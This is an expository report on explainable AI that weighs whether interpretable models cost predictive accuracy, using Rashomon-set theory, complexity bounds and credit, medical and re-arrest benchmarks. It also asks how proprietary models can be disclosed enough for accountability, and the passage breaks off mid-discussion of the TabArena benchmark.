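# Does Explainability Cost AI Performance, and Can Proprietary Models Be Transparent Enough for Accountability?

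## What explanation, transparency and accountability mean

Explainable AI is research on how people can understand what an AI system does and why. Most of the systems at issue are machine learning models, programs whose numerical rules are fitted to past data rather than written by a programmer. Banks use these models to decide on loans, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk, and American courts to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Lawmakers and scholars have argued for about a decade over how far a duty to explain these decisions should extend.

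Opponents of rules that require AI systems to be explained usually make one or both of two claims. The accuracy claim is that a model people can understand must predict less accurately, so explanation rules slow progress. The secrecy claim is that a company cannot account for its model without giving away the code or numbers that make it valuable. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) listed both worries, along with the fear that the engineering work needed for explanation would stifle innovation. Both claims depend on terms that people use loosely and often interchangeably, so this section defines them first.

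An invented lender will serve as the running example. It computes a credit score from two facts about an applicant:

score = 600 + 0.625 × (income in thousands) − 35 × (missed payments)

The lender approves anyone who scores 580 or more. An applicant with an income of 32,000 and two missed payments scores 600 + 20 − 70 = 550, so the lender refuses the application. Real credit models use many more inputs, but a reader can check every statement about this one by hand.

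### Explanation and interpretability

According to *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), an explanation needs at least someone who explains, something to explain and someone who receives the explanation. For decisions, Doshi-Velez and Kortz's group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists wanted a narrower kind of explanation, one that describes in terms a person can understand how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. A useful explanation in their sense answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the result, and why two similar cases came out differently.

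The lender's formula is enough to answer all of these questions. Missed payments lowered the applicant's score by 70 points, while income added only 20. With one missed payment, the score would have been 585 and the loan would have been approved. With two, the applicant would have needed an income of 80,000. Statements like these, which describe what would have had to differ to change the outcome, are called counterfactual explanations. They also explain why the neighbour, who earns the same but missed one payment, got the loan.

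When the model is too complicated to read in this way, a separate method has to produce the explanation after training, without changing the model. This is called a post hoc explanation, and it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the model actually computes. Suppose an analyst who cannot see the lender's formula notices that refusals cluster in one district and reports that the applicant lost the loan because of her address. Addresses might predict refusals quite well if people in that district miss more payments, but the explanation would still be false because the formula doesn't use them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the same error with race in models that predict re-arrest.

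Interpretability is a property of the model itself, and it has no settled definition. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed the literature and found the word used in several senses. In some papers it meant that a person could work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time (simulatability). In others it meant that each part of the model had its own meaning (decomposability), or that researchers understood the training procedure well enough to prove things about it (algorithmic transparency). The lender's formula is simulatable and decomposable. Whether it is algorithmically transparent depends on how the lender arrived at 0.625 and 35, which the applicant hasn't been told. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still called the concept ill-defined and used the same three notions.

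Lipton also warned against calling a model interpretable because of its type. A decision tree with thousands of branches can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a readable weight can mislead. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. Rudin describes an interpretable model as one whose builders constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the domain, but she declines to give an all-purpose definition. In this report, an inherently interpretable model is one built so that a person can follow how its inputs produce its output.

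Experiments can test whether people understand interpretable models better than black boxes. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, trained two interpretable and two black-box types of model on two policy problems, identifying students at risk of failing and estimating house prices. They asked participants to predict a model's output and name its most important feature, and found no statistically significant difference in how well people understood the two kinds. Participants who saw a decision tree tended to name the feature at its root, whether or not it was important. The study is decent evidence against assuming that people will understand a model because it is simple, but weaker evidence against using simple models, since predicting an output is a different task from finding a mistake in the model or contesting a refusal.

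### Transparency and accountability

In this report, transparency means that information about a system is available for scrutiny. Lipton uses the word to mean understanding the mechanism, which is one reason the debate gets confusing. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) argue that a system is transparent only relative to a role, to the degree that the system's structure can settle that role's legitimate questions. They apply this to a recruitment tool that a municipality was planning to adopt. A rejected candidate wants to know why they were rejected, a recruiter wants to know where the scores came from, and an auditor has to check that all candidates were treated equally. A disclosure that satisfies the recruiter may be useless to the candidate. Some questions also have no answer to disclose. If the lender never recorded which payment history it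 looked up on the day, later disclosure can't settle whether the two missed payments were really this applicant's.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The study concerns European government, but other fields can readily use its definition. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information. Transparency alone is therefore not enough for accountability, since a firm can publish everything without any particular body examining it.

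These things come apart easily in practice:

- Explanation without transparency: the lender writes "one missed payment fewer and we would have approved you" and keeps the formula to itself. People do this all the time, as Lipton points out, giving reasons for their choices although nobody can inspect the workings of their brains.
- Transparency without explanation: a lender publishes the code and all the learned numbers of a very large neural network, and no one who reads them can tell why it refused a given applicant.
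- Interpretability without transparency: the two-input formula sits in a locked drawer.
- All of these without accountability: the lender posts the formula on its website and sends every applicant reasons, but no one has the power to question it or make it pay for a mistake.

Some forms of accountability do not require an explanation. Under strict liability, a manufacturer whose badly designed product injures someone must pay, regardless of how it chose the design. American law also cannot compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. Doshi-Velez and Kortz's group treat explanation as one tool of accountability among several, alongside statistical evidence and mathematical guarantees. A record of fewer incidents than human pilots might justify an automatic landing system that explains nothing, although such a record cannot establish who was to blame for a particular crash. Strict liability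 only partly meets Bovens's stricter definition of accountability, because it imposes consequences without requiring the actor to justify its conduct. But an actor can justify its conduct without tracing a computation. A lender with an unreadable model can still defend its testing, choice of inputs and error rates to a regulator, and be fined if the defence is poor.

### Two kinds of black box

A black box is a model whose workings an outsider cannot follow. According to Rudin, the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary, or both. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, make much the same distinction between technical and deliberate opacity.

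Complexity and secrecy call for different remedies. Publishing a model achieves little if it is too complex to understand, so the options are a simpler model or a post hoc explanation. When the problem is secrecy, the remedy is to disclose the model, either to the public or to someone bound by confidentiality, which requires no research in explainable AI. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest. She reports evidence that the model is not complicated, yet outsiders may be unable even to send it test cases. With a complicated but open model, they would at least know which variables it uses.

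Wanting to keep a model secret can also lead a firm to make it more complex. A rival who could query the hypothetical lender's two-input formula would soon work it out, so, as Rudin notes, a firm that makes its money from such a formula has a reason to make it more complicated than the task requires. Cofone and Strandburg add that the decision-maker chooses the algorithm, so even technical opacity is partly a choice. That seems right, and it is a reason to ask a firm that says its model is too complex to explain whether it tried a simpler one.

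### What a firm can disclose, and to whom

Cofone and Strandburg object to treating disclosure as all or nothing. A rule has to settle what a firm discloses, when, to whom and on what legal grounds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists items that large AI laboratories could disclose, including query access, weights, system logs, records of computing use and internal email threads. The table applies the main items to the loan.

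| Item | In the loan example | Who is likely to need it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one decision | The missed payments, and what would have changed the result | The applicant, a court |
| Outputs, through query access | Scores for made-up applicants | Outside researchers, auditors |
| Error rates and outcomes by group | How often the lender refuses people who would have repaid | The public, regulators |
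| Documentation | Intended uses, test results, plans for updates | The deploying firm, regulators |
| Training data | The past loans behind the numbers 0.625 and 35 | Researchers, regulators |
| Source code | The program that reads the application and does the sum | Auditors, court experts |
| Weights (the numbers learned in training) | 600, 0.625 and −35 | Auditors, court experts |
| Logs | The inputs and score on the day of refusal | Courts, regulators |
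| Internal communications | The emails that settled on a cut-off of 580 | Courts, regulators |

A single row in the table can cover several choices. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) distinguishes describing a training set from giving access to it, which can range from a yes-or-no answer on whether a given document is in the set, to a batch of samples, to the whole set. The table includes the deploying firm because it is often a customer. A bank that buys scores from a vendor may know little more about the model than the bank's applicants do.

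The choice of audience matters because people use the same fact differently. An applicant might use the formula to pay on time or to game the score. A competitor might improve on it or simply copy it. Publication reaches all of them, so Cofone and Strandburg discuss narrower audiences: independent auditors, an expert agency, or a court that restricts who may see the material. They think a firm should in any case publish its error rates and its outcomes by group, because these reveal no secrets and don't help applicants game the score. But auditors have interests too, so it matters who pays them. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a company's own teams may currently see everything, while outside researchers can often only query the system.

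### How to measure accuracy

Plain accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right on data held back from its training. It can make a model look more useful than it is. If 95 of every 100 borrowers repay, a model that approves everybody is 95 per cent accurate but of no use to the lender.

Researchers often report AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if three borrowers who repaid (the positive cases) scored 640, 600 and 570, and two who defaulted scored 590 and 530, there are six pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. The repayer scores higher in every pair except 570 against 590, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on where the lender sets its cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing models but less useful to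 a lender whose hard cases all score near 580.

The accuracy cost of interpretability is the performance a developer gives up by requiring an interpretable model instead of using the best model of any kind. If the best unrestricted model reaches an AUC of 0.80 and the best interpretable one reaches 0.79, the cost is 0.01. The size of the cost can depend on how performance is measured. In the experiments of Bell and colleagues, black boxes and interpretable models performed similarly on general measures such as accuracy. The black boxes did better only on a measure tied to the task, precision among the top-ranked quarter of cases, which is the share of those cases that the model flagged correctly.

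### The two claims, premise by premise

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, state the trade-off with care: for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and vice versa. An opponent of explanation duties needs more than that, because "some tasks" might not include lending or medicine. Spelled out, the accuracy claim runs:

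- A1. On the tasks where a duty to explain would apply, the best interpretable model predicts markedly worse than the best black box.
- A2. A firm can meet the duty only with an interpretable model, because post hoc explanations of a black box are not good enough.
- A3. The lost accuracy, together with the cost of compliance, does more harm than the explanations do good.
- Therefore duties to explain hold back useful progress.

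The critics attack different premises. Rudin rejects A1 for most high-stakes problems but has much sympathy for A2, because she considers post hoc explanations unreliable. Crook and colleagues think complex models are better in domains such as language and images, and they defend some post hoc methods. To defend the accuracy claim, someone has to agree with Rudin that post hoc explanations are unreliable but disagree with her about accuracy.

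The secrecy claim runs:

- B1. To account for a model, a firm must show how the model computes its outputs.
- B2. Only the code or the weights can show that.
- B3. Showing the code or the weights to an overseer amounts to giving them away.
- Therefore a firm cannot account for a proprietary model and keep it proprietary.

Bovens's definition casts doubt on B1, because a lender's conduct includes its testing, its choice of cut-off and its handling of complaints as well as its calculations. B2 depends on how much an outsider can learn from queries and documents, and B3 depends on whether an overseer can be made to keep a secret.

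## Does accuracy require complexity? The theoretical arguments

The statistician Leo Breiman made an influential early statement of the accuracy claim in a 2001 essay on the "two cultures" of statistics. He contrasted data modellers, who write down an equation for how nature produced the data, with algorithmic modellers, who use whatever method predicts best. Breiman sided with the algorithmic modellers but thought their accuracy required complexity, and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors," he wrote, and he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

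Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow. His simple models seem to have been linear formulas and the trees produced by CART, a method he and three colleagues published in 1984. CART picks one split at a time by rule of thumb and never checks whether another tree of the same size would predict better. Modern algorithms can check this, often within minutes. A linear formula that includes age has to change the predicted risk by the same amount for every year of life, but the risk of re-arrest falls with age and then levels off. A generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input, can follow that shape and still fit on a sheet of paper.

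Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, had already raised a version of this objection in his response to Breiman's essay. He described a readable scorecard from his own work that slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights, but Breiman thought it was an exception.

In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, illustrated the dilemma with a chart in the call for proposals for its explainable AI programme. The chart plotted learning performance against explainability, with neural networks at the accurate, opaque end, decision trees at the readable, inaccurate end, and other methods in between. It wasn't based on an experiment, and Rudin pointed out in her 2018 paper that it used no dataset and its axes had no units. She also asked whether anyone would think it fair to judge interpretable models by comparing a 1984 tree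 algorithm with a 2018 neural network. The chart is decent evidence that people in the field believed in a trade-off, but not that they were right.

### What a restriction can cost

Part of the dilemma is simply true. Let L(f) be the true error of a model f, meaning the share of all future applicants it would get wrong. Let F be every model a lender could build, and S the interpretable ones among them. Then

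lowest L in S ≥ lowest L in F

because every model in S is also in F. A lender with perfect knowledge of the future could never gain accuracy by limiting itself to S. It might lose nothing, though. If the chance of repayment really did depend only on income and missed payments, in the proportions that the invented lender uses, its two-input formula would be the best model of any kind and a neural network could at most tie with it.

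Real lenders have to choose a model from a limited number of past loans. The true error of the interpretable model they end up with, minus the true error of the complex one, is then

(cost of the restriction with unlimited data) + (extra error of the simple model from limited data) − (extra error of the complex model from limited data)

Restricting the choice to interpretable models can lower the best achievable accuracy but can't raise it. However, a complex model can lose more accuracy than the restriction does by overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the past loans as if they were rules. When that happens, the interpretable model is more accurate.

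A standard bound from learning theory shows how the risk of overfitting depends on the number of models tried and the amount of data. Suppose a lender tests 1,000 candidate models on 1,000 past loans. With 95 per cent confidence, every candidate's error rate on those loans is within about 7 percentage points of its true rate. With a trillion candidates, the margin widens to about 12.5 points, because there are more chances for a model to fit the past loans by luck. With a million past loans, the margins are only about 0.2 and 0.4 points. Overfitting is therefore a much stronger argument for simple models at a small clinic than at a large bank. Showing that a large bank would lose little accuracy by using a simple model requires a separate reason to think that some simple model is nearly as accurate as the best complex one.

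### From noise to a simple model

Breiman supplied the starting point for such a reason. He noticed that many quite different models often predict the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. He used it against data modellers who read nature's mechanism off a single equation. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, used it to argue that simple, accurate models often exist. They define the Rashomon set of a class F as

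R(F, θ) = all f in F with L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ

where L̂ is the error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest such error, and θ is a margin that the user is willing to overlook. If a lender's best model errs on 25 per cent of past loans and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that errs on at most 26 per cent. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls inside the set.

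The argument is then that noise makes the Rashomon set larger, and that a larger set is more likely to contain a simple model. Noise means that the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. Two applicants with identical files can fare differently because one of them later loses her job. If noise reverses 20 per cent of outcomes at random, a model that would have erred on 10 per cent of cases errs on 26 per cent, because in every 100 cases it loses 18 of its 90 right answers and gains 2 of its 10 wrong ones. A model that would have erred on 14 per cent errs on 28.4 per cent. The gap between the two models shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, so if the Rashomon set has a margin of 3 points, it now includes the weaker model.

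Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a further route, which runs through the choices of the person building the model:

1. Noise makes a model's error vary more from case to case. In the example above, the variance for the better model rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
2. Error on the training data becomes a worse guide to error on new cases. In the group's bound, the main term in the possible gap grows with the square root of that variance.
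3. The analyst sees the gap on held-out data and switches to a simpler class of models. When the group added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out portions of the data) selected shallower decision trees.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, because bad models multiply faster than good ones as a class grows. The group proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions about their inputs and leaves, and observed it for trees and linear models across 19 datasets.

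They also flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets and counted the trees in each Rashomon set. On average, the number of trees rose with the noise. They admit that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like this one, not on tight theoretical bounds.

The third step weakens the argument somewhat. The analyst moves to a simpler class because it has already done better on held-out data, so the explanation is partly circular. In the group's tests, noise also reduced the best number of trees in a boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. A boosted model with fewer trees is simpler, but it may still be too complex for anyone to read.

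One argument that a large Rashomon set should contain a simple model is based on probability. If 1 per cent of 100,000 models are good, a random sample of 526 has about a 0.5 per cent chance of containing no good models. If 5 per cent are good, a sample of 104 has about the same chance. Semenova and her co-authors call this example artificial, since nobody chooses interpretable models at random. An interpretable class might contain only bad models from the larger class.

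Their main theorem therefore needs stronger assumptions. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within a small distance δ, and the loss must be smooth, so that nearby models have similar errors. If the Rashomon set is also large enough to hold several non-overlapping balls of radius δ, each ball contains at least one simple, accurate model. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) consider the closeness assumption reasonable for tabular data, where they often find that a single decision tree about five levels deep performs similarly to a boosted model.

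The argument depends mainly on the closeness assumption. If every good complex model has a simple neighbour, then so does the best one, and with a smooth loss that neighbour can be only slightly worse. A large Rashomon set mainly means that there are more such neighbours and that they don't have to be as close. Whether they exist depends on the task. Semenova and colleagues list several approximation results, including one for models made of N flat pieces, such as the leaves of a tree. With d inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving it takes four times as many leaves with two inputs and 1,024 times as many with ten, and a tree that large is no longer usefully interpretable.

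The authors concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, so they suggest trying several very different algorithms on the dataset. If these perform about equally well without overfitting, the dataset's Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for. That search can be hard, because finding the best sparse model of some kinds is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This helps explain why decision trees would have earned a B for accuracy on the computers of 1984.

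### Where noise stops helping

Rudin acknowledges that her argument has limits. In computer vision, the input determines the label, since a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair, and she puts language in the same category. On such problems, the Rashomon effect may be much weaker, and very complex neural networks dominate. At the other extreme, she cites a project she joined in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions on New York's power grid. The data included dispatchers' typed trouble tickets and electrical records going back to the 1880s, and no complex method improved on logistic regression, a simple linear model.

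Her division between noisy and non-noisy problems is useful, but noise alone can't make a simple model good enough. Suppose half the photographs in a set show chairs, and a neural network labels them all correctly while a short list of rules about pixels gets 40 per cent wrong. Flipping 20 per cent of the true labels at random makes the problem noisy, but the error rates become 20 and 44 per cent, still 24 points apart. The rule list isn't close to any good model. Noise also depends on which inputs the developer has. A lender that adds a year of bank transactions to its two inputs may be able to predict some of what looked like chance, though perhaps only with a more complicated model.

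In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that moral judgement has nothing to settle in domains where accuracy and interpretability do not conflict. They reject a common view in philosophy that designers can balance the two only by appeal to moral or social values. A genuine trade-off, they say, requires two aims that no model can satisfy together and a hard choice, in which each option is better than the other in some respect. Once the domain and purpose are clear, they argue, either one model achieves both aims or one option is preferable on purely epistemic grounds, meaning reasons to do with gaining true beliefs.

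The Rashomon argument fits well with the possibility that one model can be both accurate and explainable. Evidence alone seems less likely to settle cases where explainability does reduce accuracy. Suppose an opaque network finds two more cancers per thousand scans than a readable model, but doctors can catch the readable model's mistakes more easily. Researchers can estimate by experiment how many patients each choice would harm. To choose between a few missed cancers and needless surgery for other patients, someone still has to judge how bad each harm is.

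### How long a complete explanation has to be

The Rashomon argument is about whether a simple model exists. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, start from the explanation instead and ask how short it can be if it leaves nothing out. Their answer, which they call a quadrilemma, is that no AI system can combine a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. They derive it from an inequality:

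E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[length of explanation] + small terms ≥ E[C(Y|X)]

E stands for an average over the inputs X and correct outputs Y that occur in the task. The other quantities are:

- **Log perplexity**, −log Q(Y|X), measures performance. Q(Y|X) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output. If it gives a probability of 1/8, the log perplexity is 3 bits, and a perfect prediction scores 0.
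- **The length of a completely faithful explanation**, in bits. The explanation must be a text from which a fixed program can compute, to any precision, the probability the model gives to every possible output for that input. Length stands in for interpretability, on the ground that nobody can understand a text too long to read.
- **Conditional Kolmogorov complexity**, C(Y|X), is the length of the shortest program that produces the output when given the input. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million random digits have a complexity of about 3.3 million bits.

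The proof combines the explanation and a code into a program that produces the correct output. A computer recovers the model's probabilities from the explanation, then uses them to decode the output. A good code takes only about −log Q(Y|X) bits. No program for the output can be shorter than C(Y|X). The small terms account for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends, plus a constant.

A model that recites a particular table of a million random digits on request has a log perplexity of zero, but the table's complexity is about 3.3 million bits, so a complete explanation of the model has to contain more or less the whole table. If the correct output is instead a fresh string of a million random digits each time, the complexity is just as high, but even the best model has an equally high log perplexity, and "every digit is equally likely" explains that model completely. Suzuki and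 Wang's result therefore matters for tasks whose correct output is complex but predictable. They expect language and image generation to be like this, though they acknowledge that nobody can compute the complexity of such tasks.

The inequality seems weaker than the name quadrilemma suggests. A program can simply print its output, so C(Y|X) is never much greater than the length of the output. For a chatbot's answer of 300 words, the inequality cannot require an explanation much longer than 300 words, which anyone can read. Suzuki and Wang point out that the weights of a model with seven billion parameters run to 56 billion bits even in compressed form, about 14 years of reading round the clock. But those weights are only one complete explanation, and the theorem doesn't establish that the shortest is anywhere near as long. The constant depends on the program that interprets the explanation,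 and the more knowledge is built into that program, the less the explanation needs to contain. The bound could become severe if the explanation also had to cover the network's internal activity, which Suzuki and Wang allow for by treating the internal numbers as part of the output.

The inequality places no constraint on explanations of a loan decision, because "approve" or "refuse" takes a single bit, which is absorbed into the constant. It also applies only to complete explanations, whether of a model's behaviour on a single input or on all inputs, so partial reasons are exempt even when outputs are long. "Your missed payments lowered your score by 70 points" is a partial reason, and so is a counterfactual explanation. Suzuki and Wang recommend explanations of this kind, limited to the parts that matter for the application.

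They then conclude that industry and public institutions should assume that explanations will remain unfaithful. That wording doesn't distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones. The sentence about the 70 points is incomplete but true of the invented lender's formula. It would be false to tell the same applicant that she was denied the loan because of her address, and the theorem doesn't justify saying so.

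### How far a simpler account can approximate a model

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, allows explanations to be slightly wrong and studies how the error falls as they get longer. Rao defines an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for the model f. The explanation error ε(k) is the smallest error that any g with a program of at most k bits can achieve. If k is smaller than the complexity of f, this error is greater than zero. That is almost true by definition, because if a shorter g matched f on every input, its program would also be a program for f, and f would be simpler than supposed.

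Rao's other bounds give more detail on how large the error has to be. For Lipschitz functions, whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes, the complexity of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs but only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. The exponential growth must apply only to the hardest of these functions, since a weighted sum of a hundred inputs is also Lipschitz and fits on a page. It is much the same obstacle as the multiplying leaves in the approximation result above. Explanations that need to hold only in one region can be far simpler than explanations of the whole model. A curve looks almost straight close up, so a few weights may accurately describe how a complex credit model treats applicants similar to one person but fail for someone with ten times the income.

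Rao also proves that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible explanation error. The word "unrestricted" is important because nearly all possible functions lack a short explanation. A model that answers yes or no from 20 yes-or-no inputs can be any of 2^1,048,576 functions, and fewer than 2^(k+1) of them have a program of k bits or less. But a credit regulator only needs to know whether some explainable function predicts repayment well.

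### Where the two results meet and part

The Rashomon argument and Suzuki and Wang's inequality are compatible, and their treatments of noise support each other. Randomness in the outcomes raises log perplexity and complexity together, so it does not require a longer explanation. In the Rashomon argument, it brings simple models closer to the best ones. Suzuki and Wang also say that their quadrilemma would not be a problem if a short program could reproduce the true relation between inputs and outputs. Rudin concedes that complex networks are better suited to language and vision.

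Suzuki and Wang think that developers should give up complete faithfulness in most applications, and that rules on AI should assume this. Rudin would keep faithfulness and change the model. For a credit score built from a table of data, her advice is better supported, because the inequality does not constrain a yes-or-no decision and a readable scorecard is its own complete explanation. If regulators applied Suzuki and Wang's advice to lending, they would excuse lenders from a standard that many could probably meet.

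An interpretable model that could replace a complex one does not necessarily explain the complex model's decisions, however. Two models in the same Rashomon set can be equally accurate and still disagree about individuals. If each is wrong about 26 per cent of applicants, they could in principle disagree about 52 per cent. They can also rely on different facts. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled an external risk estimate in a credit dataset from FICO, the loss of a boosted-tree model rose by 18 per cent, while that of an interpretable model of similar accuracy rose by 1 per cent. A bank can offer the interpretable model as its reason for refusing someone only if it used that model, rather than the boosted trees, to make the decision.

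Neither theory settles whether a model that classifies chest X-rays with a yes-or-no output must be complex to be accurate. The output is far too short for the inequality to require a long explanation. But the input has a million pixels, and the Rashomon argument doesn't guarantee that a simple model will come close to the best network on inputs that large. For such tasks, researchers have to measure how much accuracy a simple model loses.

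## Measured accuracy costs in credit, medicine and criminal justice

Most measurements of the accuracy cost use tables with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them. Lenders, hospitals and courts keep much of their information in this form. The accuracy cost is clearer for images. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by business-school researchers, recommends that companies start with simple models but lists image-based medical diagnosis among the uses where a black box may be the only feasible approach.

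### How three interpretable models reach a prediction

The invented lender's formula adds 0.625 points for every extra thousand of income, whether the applicant earns 20,000 or 200,000. A GAM replaces each straight line with a curve. For a yes-or-no outcome it has the form

log-odds of repayment = b + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments)

where b is a starting value and f₁ and f₂ are the curves. Log-odds are a way of writing a probability so that contributions can simply be added, with 0 standing for 50 per cent. Suppose b is 2.0, an income of 32,000 contributes −0.2 and two missed payments contribute −1.4. The total is 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of repayment. If one missed payment contributes only −0.5, the total for an applicant with one is 1.3, or 79 per cent. The second missed payment does more damage than the first, which a straight line can't express, but a reader can still check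 the sum by hand.

Lenders have long used models like this. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats scoring systems, which assign a whole number of points to each fact, as a special case of linear models, and linear models as a special case of GAMs.

An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves come from a large number of very small decision trees:

1. Every curve starts flat, so all applicants get the same prediction.
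2. The algorithm fits a small tree to the remaining errors, using income alone, and adds a fraction of the result to the income curve.
3. It does the same for missed payments, then goes back to income, and keeps cycling through the inputs.
4. At the end it adds up all the income trees to make one stepped curve, and does the same for missed payments.

XGBoost, a popular black box, also adds up many small trees, but each tree can combine several inputs, so the total doesn't separate into one curve per input. EBMs usually allow a few pairs of inputs to interact. Missed payments might matter more at low incomes, for example, and a coloured grid would show this. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes evidence that such pairs make GAMs substantially more accurate while keeping them interpretable. That seems right for a model with five grids, but it is doubtful that a reader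 could still interpret one with fifty.

A rule list works differently. The reader starts at the top, and the first rule that fits the case decides it. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than one case in a hundred to improve the list's score. If the first two rules of a list already do worse than the best complete list so far, the algorithm skips every list that begins with those two. When the search finishes, it has proved that no other list made from the same conditions scores better.

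### Predicting re-arrest

The best-known comparisons concern COMPAS, the secret tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested it on records of about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for a logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions.

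CORELS produced this list from the same county's records:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict re-arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict re-arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

The model was about as accurate as COMPAS, and anyone can see that it treats young men differently from young women and object to that.

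These results are strong evidence that the courts gained no accuracy by using a secret model. They are weaker evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy, because COMPAS may itself be a fairly simple formula. Dressel and Farid did train a more flexible model on seven facts about each defendant, but it was no more accurate than the one that used two. That fits the argument that noise narrows the accuracy gap between simple and complex models, since a model that is wrong about a third of defendants is probably missing a lot of information that no court record contains.

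### Studies that found little cost

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts an early result by the statistician David Hand, who showed that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of much more complex ones. If a complex model cuts the error rate from 30 per cent to 10, a simple one with 90 per cent of its power cuts it to 12, and whether that two-point difference matters depends on the decision.

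Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven types of GAM with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They used 68,500 runs to search widely for good settings for each model, and concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. Their result refutes the claim that an interpretable model must be less accurate, but black-box models could still be more accurate than interpretable ones more often than the reverse.

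The study behind the INSEAD article covered 90 datasets. The best black box beat the best readable model on 68.9 per cent of them, and the readable model did at least as well on the other 31 per cent. The article reports that a company could use a readable model without sacrificing accuracy on almost 70 per cent of nearly 100 datasets, which appears to be a mistake.

The results are still fairly encouraging for interpretable models, because the black box was only slightly more accurate on most datasets and far more accurate on only a few. The study also used a strict definition of interpretable, allowing at most seven rules, tree nodes or coefficients. A GAM with a curve for each of 20 inputs wouldn't have qualified, and the researchers didn't test any GAMs. The accuracy gap tended to be larger where a straight line separated the two outcomes poorly, and smaller where more of the data was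 irrelevant noise.

### What TabArena found

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of a loss of accuracy. The researchers kept only 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks, rejecting duplicates, artificial data, very small datasets and images stored as tables, among others. They ran 16 models, including the EBM, and for most tried 200 random settings as well as the default. They also tested ensembles, which average the predictions of several versions of a model.

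The benchmark ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. Two models "play" on each dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. The difference between their ratings then gives the expected result:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

The best-rated model was RealMLP, an ensemble of neural networks, with a rating of 1569. The EBM ensemble scored 1292 and the ensemble of linear models 919. The 277-point gap between RealMLP and the EBM ensemble implies that the EBM ensemble has about a 17 per cent chance of beating RealMLP on a given dataset.

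Elo counts how often a model loses and ignores by how much. For that, Erickson and colleagues also report what they call improvability:

improvability = (model's error − best model's error) / model's error

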